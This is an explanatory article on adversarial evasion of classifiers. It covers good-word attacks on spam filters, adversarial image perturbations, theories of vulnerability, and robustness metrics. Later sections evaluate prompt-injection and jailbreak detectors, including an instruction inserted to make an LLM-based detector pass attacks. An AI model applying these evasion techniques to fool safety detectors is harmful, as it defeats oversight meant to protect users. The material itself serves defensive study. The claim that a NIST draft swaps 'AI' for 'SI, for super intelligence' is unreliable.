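# Adversarial manipulation of classifier scores and the loss of effectiveness it causes

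## What is a model's score, and what does it mean to manipulate it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, antivirus companies use them to recognise malware, and banks use them to pick out fraudulent payments. In most classifiers, a model gives the input a number, called its score, and the system then acts on the score, usually by comparing it with a threshold. Someone who chooses the input, such as the sender of an email, therefore has some influence over the score. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately using that influence to make the score wrong, so that spam reaches an inbox or malware runs undetected. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks and the defences against them.

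### From input to decision

The spam filters of the early 2000s are a good place to see how this works, because their arithmetic is simple. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined the most popular type, the naive Bayes filter. During training, such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies becomes the word's weight, which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. The score of a new message is a sum:

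score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the share of spam in all incoming mail. The second adds up the weights of the words in the message, under the "naive" assumption that each word occurs independently of the others.

A sum of this kind is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 50% and a logit of 2.2 to 90%. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and that a message contains the words "pills" (weight +2.5), "discount" (+2.1) and "Tuesday" (−1.2). These weights are invented, but real filters follow the same steps. The score is 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. A filter with its threshold at 90% blocks the message, with a margin of 1.2 on the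 logit scale. If the sender adds "minutes" (−0.8) and "attached" (−0.6), the score falls to 2.0 and the probability to 88%, so the message gets through while still advertising the same pills.

The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) calculated it for a filter that earns one point for each correct decision and loses one point for each spam message it lets through. If the filter loses 10 points for blocking a legitimate message, it should block only when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. If it loses 1,000 points, the odds must exceed 500 to 1, or 99.8%. On a corpus of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 points increased the number of missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and reduced the number of wrongly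 blocked messages from two to one.

A high threshold also makes an attacker's work easier, because a spam message's score doesn't have to fall as far for the message to get through. Lowd and Meek ran their main tests with filters that wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. When they briefly tried a limit of 5%, which requires a higher threshold, the filters were more vulnerable.

Neural networks follow the same pattern with more outputs. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories computes one logit for each category. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The system usually picks the category with the highest probability, so its decision changes when another category overtakes that one rather than when a score crosses a fixed threshold.

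### What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately chosen or altered to make the model's score wrong. Researchers mostly call this an "adversarial example", but their definitions differ on whether the change must be small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term in its glossary as any modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, without requiring the change to be small. The broader definition suits spam better, because a spammer can append a hundred words to a message as long as the recipient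 still reads the advertisement.

Three other things can make a classifier fail. Random noise alters an input without regard to the model, so it seldom makes the changes that move the score most. Ordinary change in the data, or drift, happens for reasons unrelated to the classifier, whereas an adversary's changes depend on the classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues pointed out. Poisoning, or tampering with the training data, corrupts the model before anyone uses it, while an adversarial input leaves the model unchanged and exploits errors it already has. NIST calls attacks that use such inputs evasion.

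### The threat model

Whether a filter withstands attack depends on the attacker. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and can change.

The most common goal is a missed detection, as with spam or malware. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that their attacker wanted only this, though they noted that an adversary might also try to cause false alarms, for example to annoy users into switching off a filter. When there are many categories, an attack may be targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. An attacker may also want only to shift the model's confidence without changing the label, which is useful wherever the score itself has consequences. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that sends pages with uncertain scores to human analysts.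 In such a system, a small shift can determine whether a person ever looks at the page.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or a substitute model to practise on. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights. White-box access is often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study it is that it tests a system against the worst case.

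Lowd and Meek found that attackers needed fewer added words when they could test the filter. An attacker who could only guess which words the filter scored as legitimate, using public word lists and an archive of spam, had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked had to add 30.

The last part of the threat model is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In image research the budget is usually a fixed number, written ε. Dalvi and colleagues derived theirs from the attacker's incentives. Their spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one point for each added word, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. They also assumed that the attacker knew every parameter of the filter, which they conceded was unlikely in practice.

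NIST is revising its taxonomy. It published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on November 9, 2026, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft still classifies attacks by learning method, by stage of the model's life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it now concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which take actions of their own to carry out tasks, and has a new index for those attacks. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". The 2025 edition remains the most recent final version.

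### Measuring the size of a change

A budget needs a unit. For images, researchers treat the picture as a long list of pixel values and subtract the original from the altered version. The result is a list of differences, δ, and a norm condenses that list into one number. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states the usual definition in these terms: an adversarial example is a natural-looking input that lies at a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real one and yet receives the wrong output. Three norms are in common use:

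- L∞ is the largest single difference, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L1 is the sum of all the differences, Σ |δᵢ|.

The choice of norm determines which attacks the budget allows. For example, suppose an image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in all three norms. An L∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the slight change to every pixel but not the full change to one pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse. To interpret a limit, readers need to know which norm it uses and how the pixels are scaled.

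All of these norms approximate whether a person would still see the same thing, which is harder to measure. They work tolerably well for images. Text is more difficult because a word is either there or not, so no change is tiny. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Dalvi and colleagues had already tried several rules for what their spammer could change. One rule limited the number of added words, which is the L1 norm when each word is recorded as present or absent. With a limit of 20 words, all 481 spam messages got past the standard filter. With a limit of 200 added characters, 477 did. A third rule was meant to preserve the meaning of the advertisement, so the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, up to 20 per message, and 408 messages got through. This rule held the attacker back somewhat,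 though using listed synonyms only roughly guarantees that a message still reads as intended.

Software has a stricter requirement, since the altered program must still run and do its job. Making small changes to a program's bytes as if they were pixels usually breaks the file. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem for network traffic, where methods borrowed from images produced inputs that could not exist. Many detectors also work on features extracted from a file, such as counts or flags, and feature values that would fool the detector may not correspond to any working program. Budgets for malware therefore tend to be lists of permitted operations, such as adding content that the program never uses.

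### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were adding innocent words to their messages before researchers had a theory of the practice. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the attacker. The attacker looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that will move the message's score to the threshold, and sends the altered message only if that penalty is less than the message's value. The filter can then anticipate these changes. In their tests, a filter that did so reduced the number of missed messages from 481 to 93 when the attacker added words, but it had the advantage of knowing the attacker's penalties exactly.

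The following year, Lowd and Meek tested filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. They also found that a newer type of filter, the maximum entropy filter, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms but relied much more heavily on a few features. Its single most legitimate-looking feature provided 63% of the score change that the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. An attacker still had to find such features, and naive Bayes was, on the whole, somewhat easier to beat by guessing without feedback.

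The score in these filters is a plain sum, so the attacker only has to find the right weights. In 2013 two groups independently showed that more complicated models were open to the same kind of attack. One group, Battista Biggio and colleagues, published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they altered an image that any person would read as a 3 until a classifier reliably labelled it a 7. They then experimented with malicious PDF files, relying on how easily new objects can be inserted into a PDF.

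The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on deep neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* tested whether a network that recognises objects well also tolerates tiny changes to a picture, as was commonly expected. They searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would give an image a label of their choosing. Dalvi's spammer had to solve nearly the same problem, with words in place of pixels and cost in place of distance. They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised a series of photographs correctly, but labelled each one an ostrich after alterations that were hard to see.

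Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes to handwritten digits harm a classifier far more than random noise does. One small network misread only 1.64% of unaltered test digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (the L2 norm divided by 28, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) brought its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5%. A much simpler linear classifier misread 7.4% of unaltered test digits, more than four times the network's error rate, yet bringing its accuracy to zero took slightly larger adversarial changes, averaging 0.062.

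## Why can a small change to an input move a score so far?

Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as their neural network, so depth alone can't explain adversarial inputs. The linear case is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Adding up small changes

Like the early spam filters, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum: s = w·x + b, where w·x stands for Σ wᵢxᵢ and b is a constant. Adding a change δ to the input shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, no δᵢ may be larger than ε, so each term contributes at most ε|wᵢ|. To push the score up, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every term then reaches its limit at once:

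largest shift = ε Σ |wᵢ|

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale image, and each weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If ε is 0.02, each pixel changes by about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changing one pixel by this amount moves the score by only 0.0002, but changing all 10,000 can move it by 2.0. That is enough to lower the logit from +1 to −1, and the probability from 73% to 27%.

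Random noise of the same size barely moves the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The deliberate change moves the score 100 times as far because it matches the sign of every weight, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues, who published the derivation, found that training a network with random noise gave it little protection. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

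### Gradients and margins

A deep network's score is not a fixed weighted sum, but for small enough changes it behaves like one:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ

The gradient ∇s(x) takes the place of the weights, so the largest shift is roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Because the gradient varies from one input to another, this approximation gets worse as the change to the input grows. Stronger attacks therefore recompute the gradient many times as they change the input.

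The margin of an input is its distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another. For a linear classifier with its threshold at zero, the margin is |s| / √(Σ wᵢ²) in the L2 norm and |s| / Σ |wᵢ| in the L∞ norm. An input with a logit of 1 in the example above has an L2 margin of 1 but an L∞ margin of only 0.01, half the attacker's budget. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states the general condition that a small change is enough to change the answer when |w·x| is much smaller than the length of w. The score alone therefore doesn't determine how close an input is to the boundary.

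Researchers also use "margin" for the gap between a network's two highest logits. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves that a change to the input can flip the decision only if this gap is at most √2 times the L2 norm of the resulting change in the logits. Closing a gap of 2 therefore requires a change in the logits with an L2 norm of at least 1.41, which is reached when the highest falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1. A wide gap offers little protection if the logits change quickly with the input. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists large Jacobians, the tables of gradients for all of a network's outputs, among the properties that researchers have linked to vulnerability.

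### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the problem to engineers' choice of components that respond nearly linearly, which makes networks easier to train but leaves them open to the arithmetic above. As evidence, the researchers used an attack that takes a single step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. This is the best possible attack on a linear model but should often fail on a strongly curved one. Yet it produced the 89.4% error rate, with a budget of 0.25, in a type of network that misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. Linearity could also explain why one adversarial input often misleads several models, since models that learn the same task would end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a shallow linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

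A later test found evidence against the assumption that a network's response is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located every point where the response changes slope along a line between two inputs. Images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and the slope changed more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The score therefore doesn't change at a constant rate between an image and its altered version, but it could still rise most of the way, in which case small contributions would still add up.

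Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that multi-step attacks outperform the single-step attack, which suggests that curvature matters. They also cite an alternative explanation from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, that the boundary tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Such a tilt would reduce accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, because they seldom differ in those directions.

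### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small adversarial change can destroy or reverse the correlation. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, including patterns that people cannot perceive.

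Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different category, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When they had picked the new categories at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all the images in a category received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

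Two researchers soon raised objections. Gabriel Goh showed that robust features can leak into the random version and account for a small part of its accuracy. This problem affects the harder version less, because robust features there count against the correct answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial inputs that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and found that a new network could learn nothing useful from them.

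In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made images that fooled one network but not four others of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Training on these images gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing. Some adversarial inputs therefore exploit quirks of a single network, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs".

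To estimate how common these are, they measured how far each successful attack moved the average output of the other four networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks that moved that average by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories. The last column is for networks given sharpness-aware training, which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly.

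| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Quirks explain many of the smallest successful changes, but almost none at 8/255, the most common size limit for CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training reduced the share of successful changes that quirks explain, but the average change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.013 in the L∞ norm. This is good evidence that quirks and shared features are separate weaknesses, provided that networks with different starting points learn the same features, as the measure assumes.

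Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, trained face-recognition networks to rely more on non-robust features, and the networks became easier to fool. This fits the theory, but the training also directly rewarded the networks for outputting an attacker's label. The researchers combined this with ordinary training because, they say, non-robust features alone cannot give competitive accuracy on high-resolution faces.

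A network can resist small changes without having learned the features people use. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. An average near 50% was inevitable, since the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

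### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theories holds that adversarial inputs are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, review a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about inputs whose values all lie between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of this space to a category, then a random member of the category is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a wrong answer, with probability at least

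1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the category's highest probability density. For a category spread evenly over the whole space, U is 1, and at a distance of 1 the probability is at least 99.3%. Two random images of CIFAR-10 size, with 3,072 values each, are about 23 apart.

Real photographs are not spread out like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each category's images in three collections and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With values of U that match this shrinkage, the formula gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. They also trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and found that larger pictures were easier to attack. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor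 of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images.

The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total L2 change needed to fool these networks grew even though the change to each pixel shrank. The total more than doubled for the food photographs and rose by about 30% for the AI-generated images. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

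Salvatore and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the high dimension of the region a network confidently assigns to a category. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a category a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one category varied in about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension that lay farther from random images. The dimension and distance measurements are not independent, though, because images that start as noise and move only a short way to reach the region keep most of the noise's variety, which makes the measured dimension high.

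### Too little training data

Perhaps networks could learn robust boundaries from more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a simple model in which each category follows a bell-shaped distribution, robust learning requires many more examples than ordinary learning, and the number required grows at least with the square root of the input dimension. Four times as many pixels would then require at least twice as many examples. Salvatore and colleagues note that adding synthetic images to the training set improves robustness in practice.

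Two experiments count against the older idea that adversarial inputs exploit accidents of a particular training set. In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the patterns helped on new photographs, which accidental patterns would not do. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks with different random starting points, which should have averaged out their individual quirks, but an attack on the whole group still caused an error rate of 91.1%. Neither result contradicts Schmidt and colleagues, because a pattern can be real and predictive even when there is too little data to teach a network to do without it.

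### Confidently wrong scores

An attacker can push the score past the decision boundary. In the linear example, doubling the budget to 0.04 shifts the score by 4.0, so a logit of +1 becomes −3. The classifier now gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, more than the 73% it gave the right one. The calculation includes no check for unusual inputs. The softmax output depends only on the differences between the logits, and a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

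Goodfellow and colleagues found the same in practice. Their deep network misread adversarial digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they gave a similar network 10,000 images of pure noise, it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit for 98.35% of them. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near patterns it has stored, misread 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the data well.

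High confidence can even be a sign of attack. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255 and compared their confidence on clean and attacked images. When a clean image was paired at random with an attacked one, the clean image had the higher confidence only 37% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On clean images alone, the same networks had higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one in 92% of pairs. A system that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore catch many ordinary errors but miss the attacks that push the score furthest.

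## How is the loss in effectiveness measured?

Most measures of the loss count wrong decisions, because manipulating a score usually matters when it changes a decision. These measures differ in which inputs they include and which threshold they use, so the same attack can look much worse by one measure than by another.

### Success rate, TPR and robust accuracy

Suppose a detector receives 1,000 malicious files and catches 950 of them, a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. An attacker then alters the files so that 760 of the 950 evade detection. The attack success rate is 760 / 950, or 80%. The detector still catches 190 files, so its TPR has fallen by 76 percentage points, to 19%. Counting the 50 files it missed from the start, the detector now misses 810 of the 1,000, or 81%.

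Either 80% or 81% could appear in a paper as the attack success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks and defences for image classifiers, divides by the number of inputs that the classifier first got right:

attack success rate = initially correct inputs that become errors / all initially correct inputs

Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 files, and an attack then gets 760 of those 950 past it. Dividing by the files the detector originally caught gives a success rate of 80%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all test inputs and also counts inputs the model already got wrong as successes, which gives 81%. The gap is wider for less accurate models. If the detector had caught only 500 files and the attack had got 400 of them past it, the two definitions would give 80% and 90%.

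The first definition doesn't show how good the detector was to begin with. A detector that catches ten of the 1,000 files and then loses eight of them also has a success rate of 80% against it. Robust accuracy includes the errors that a model makes without any attack, but mixes them with the errors that the attack causes:

robust accuracy = inputs classified correctly under attack / all inputs

Robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy, because a classifier with 60% robust accuracy may have fallen from 95% or from 62%. If an attack never turns an error into a correct answer, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), where the success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack. In practice, attacks correct some errors by accident. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated success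 rates for 36 image models and 19 attacks without using the record of which images each model had first classified correctly. These accidental corrections made the estimates 3.09 points too low on average.

Relative changes can make a loss look larger or smaller than it is. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a language model will read. The smallest detector missed 83.7% of attacks in stand-alone prompts and 96.7% of those that hid an instruction in a document to divert the model from its task. The miss rate rose by 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 16%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 16.3% to 3.3%, a relative drop of 80%, the same as in the example with files. Readers can calculate any of these figures if they have both the starting and the final rate.

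### Budgets, distances and queries

A success rate holds only for a particular perturbation budget. For a fuller picture, researchers look for the smallest successful perturbation of each input:

r(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which the model misclassifies x′

An input that the model already misclassifies has r(x) = 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of inputs with r(x) greater than ε. Plotting that share against ε gives the accuracy curve, and the median of r(x) is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%.

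*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending the curve of accuracy against perturbation size until accuracy reaches zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The paper also advises against reporting a success rate for attacks without a size limit, because such an attack should always succeed, if only by replacing the input with a real member of another category. The informative number is the mean or median distance the attack needed. An attack seldom guarantees that the successful change it finds is the smallest, so measured distances tend to be too large, especially when the attack is weak.

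Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it. Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on clean accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 95% to zero at a budget of 8/255, and another's falls from 80% to zero at 9/255. The first model has the larger area, although the second is more accurate at budgets between about 5/255 and 9/255.

Averages and medians also hide the most fragile inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 does not show how small a change can make the most fragile inputs fail. The other 10% might fail only near the limit, or at a quarter of it. The paper proposes searching for the most fragile inputs and treating failures as more severe when smaller changes cause them.

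In a black-box attack, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, the number of queries is another measure of the effort required. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on common image benchmarks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Averaging over successful attacks alone can understate the effort. If an attack succeeds on ten of 100 inputs after 100 queries each and gives up on the rest after 10,000 queries each, the average per successful input is 100, but the attacker has used 901,000 queries in total, or 90,100 per success. Cinà and colleagues therefore give every attack in their benchmark the same limit on the combined number of model runs and gradient computations.

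### Several attacks on the same inputs

Different attacks often succeed on different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them, with 10 images in common. Robust accuracy is 60% against each attack, and so is the average. But the model classifies only 30 images correctly under both attacks, so an attacker who can try both reduces accuracy to 30%.

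Carlini and colleagues recommend this second calculation, which takes the worst result for each input before averaging over inputs. It also settles comparisons between two defences when each does better against a different attack. They add that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. The calculation suits an attacker who can check which attack has worked. An attacker who must choose one method in advance and gets one try will do less damage.

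### Score shifts, TPR at a fixed FPR, and AUC

The simplest measure that uses the scores themselves is the mean score shift:

mean shift = (1/n) Σ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)]

The change in mean score doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many decisions changed. Biswas used a language model as an injection detector and inserted a short instruction to the detector in about 210 malicious inputs. The detector's mean score, on a 0-to-1 scale, fell only from 0.049 to 0.017, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The change in the mean also combined 31 attacks that the detector newly missed with ten that it newly caught. The same instruction raised the mean score of a conventional classifier, Prompt-Guard-2, from 0.029 to 0.353 and cut its miss rate from 55.7% to 4.3%.

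Detectors need a measure tied to the false alarms that their operators can tolerate. For TPR at 1% FPR, the threshold τ is the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless items:

TPR at 1% FPR = share of malicious items with s(x) > τ

AUC covers all thresholds at once. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) computes it by comparing every target item with every harmless one:

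AUC = pairs in which the target item scores higher / all pairs

The same paper notes that detectors with different behaviour can have the same AUC. An attacker can exploit this. Suppose an attack spreads the malicious items' scores evenly between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the harmless scores. The average malicious item still scores above 94.5% of harmless items, so AUC is about 0.945, which looks excellent. But no malicious item exceeds the 99th percentile, so TPR at 1% FPR is zero. At 5% FPR the detector would catch 44% of the malicious items, and at 10% FPR it would catch all of them.

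Something similar happens with real detectors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. One detector, MTK, compares the model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them with its threshold set for a 5% FPR. On Llama-2, its TPR for the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The researchers used published jailbreaks, so the attackers had not tried to evade the detector. With the FPR limited to 1%, none of the detectors that examine a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over twelve families, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

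TPR at a low FPR became a common measure in privacy research. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces its spread to 2022 work by Carlini and colleagues, which showed that attacks meant to reveal whether a record was in a model's training data could look strong on average yet identify nobody at realistic thresholds. The measure describes only one operating point, and a tiny difference in the permitted FPR would have greatly changed the Llama-2 result. This is a reason to report TPR at two or three FPRs, or the whole curve.

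The choice of measure can also change which detector looks best. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. The detector with the highest AUC, 0.92, ranked fifth by F1 at a threshold of 0.5. F1 combines TPR with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The second-best detector by F1 wrongly flagged 59% of real photographs. Across all detectors, the correlation between the AUC and F1 rankings was only 0.35.

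### Frozen and reset thresholds

The operator of a deployed detector usually chooses its threshold before an attack, so measuring performance at that threshold shows how well the detector works for users when the attack begins. Measuring again after resetting the threshold shows how much of the loss a better threshold could recover.

If the attack alters only malicious inputs, resetting the threshold to the same FPR recovers no detections, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores, which haven't changed. In the example with an AUC of 0.945, the operator can recover the lost detections only by accepting up to ten times as many false alarms.

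Sometimes the original threshold was badly placed. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) describes a 5G attack detector that, in an SMS scenario, scored every attack higher than all the harmless traffic but scored most attacks below 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised F1 from 4.82% to 99.55% without any false alarms. The researchers chose the new threshold on half of their 168 attack samples and tested it on the other half. An operator facing a new attack may have no labelled samples for choosing a threshold. In a second scenario, with silent calls, F1 averaged only 48.5% even after resetting the threshold and varied widely between training runs.

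Biswas froze each detector's threshold at a 1% FPR on ordinary prompts and then tested it on documents containing hidden instructions that diverted the model from its task:

| Detector | AUC | Attacks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as detector | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 0.585 | 96.7% | 2.7% |
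| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |

No threshold would make the last three detectors useful, because they hardly separate attacks from harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2 ranks them worse than chance. Biswas attributes the first detector's failure entirely to the threshold. That detector has room to improve, since it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and the limit was 1%. But its AUC of 0.909 doesn't guarantee that resetting the threshold would catch many more attacks within that limit, as the example with an AUC of 0.945 shows.

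Harmless inputs can change as well, and then the frozen threshold no longer gives the intended FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but the detectors then missed attacks that the looser thresholds had caught. A simpler detector, a linear classifier trained on Llama-2's internal activity, caught 95.4% of attacks with the original threshold and 70.5% after the reset.

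### Base rates and expected cost

TPR and FPR each describe one kind of input, so neither depends on how common attacks are. The consequences do. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, discuss the expected cost, which weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost per input = p × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

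where p is the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks.

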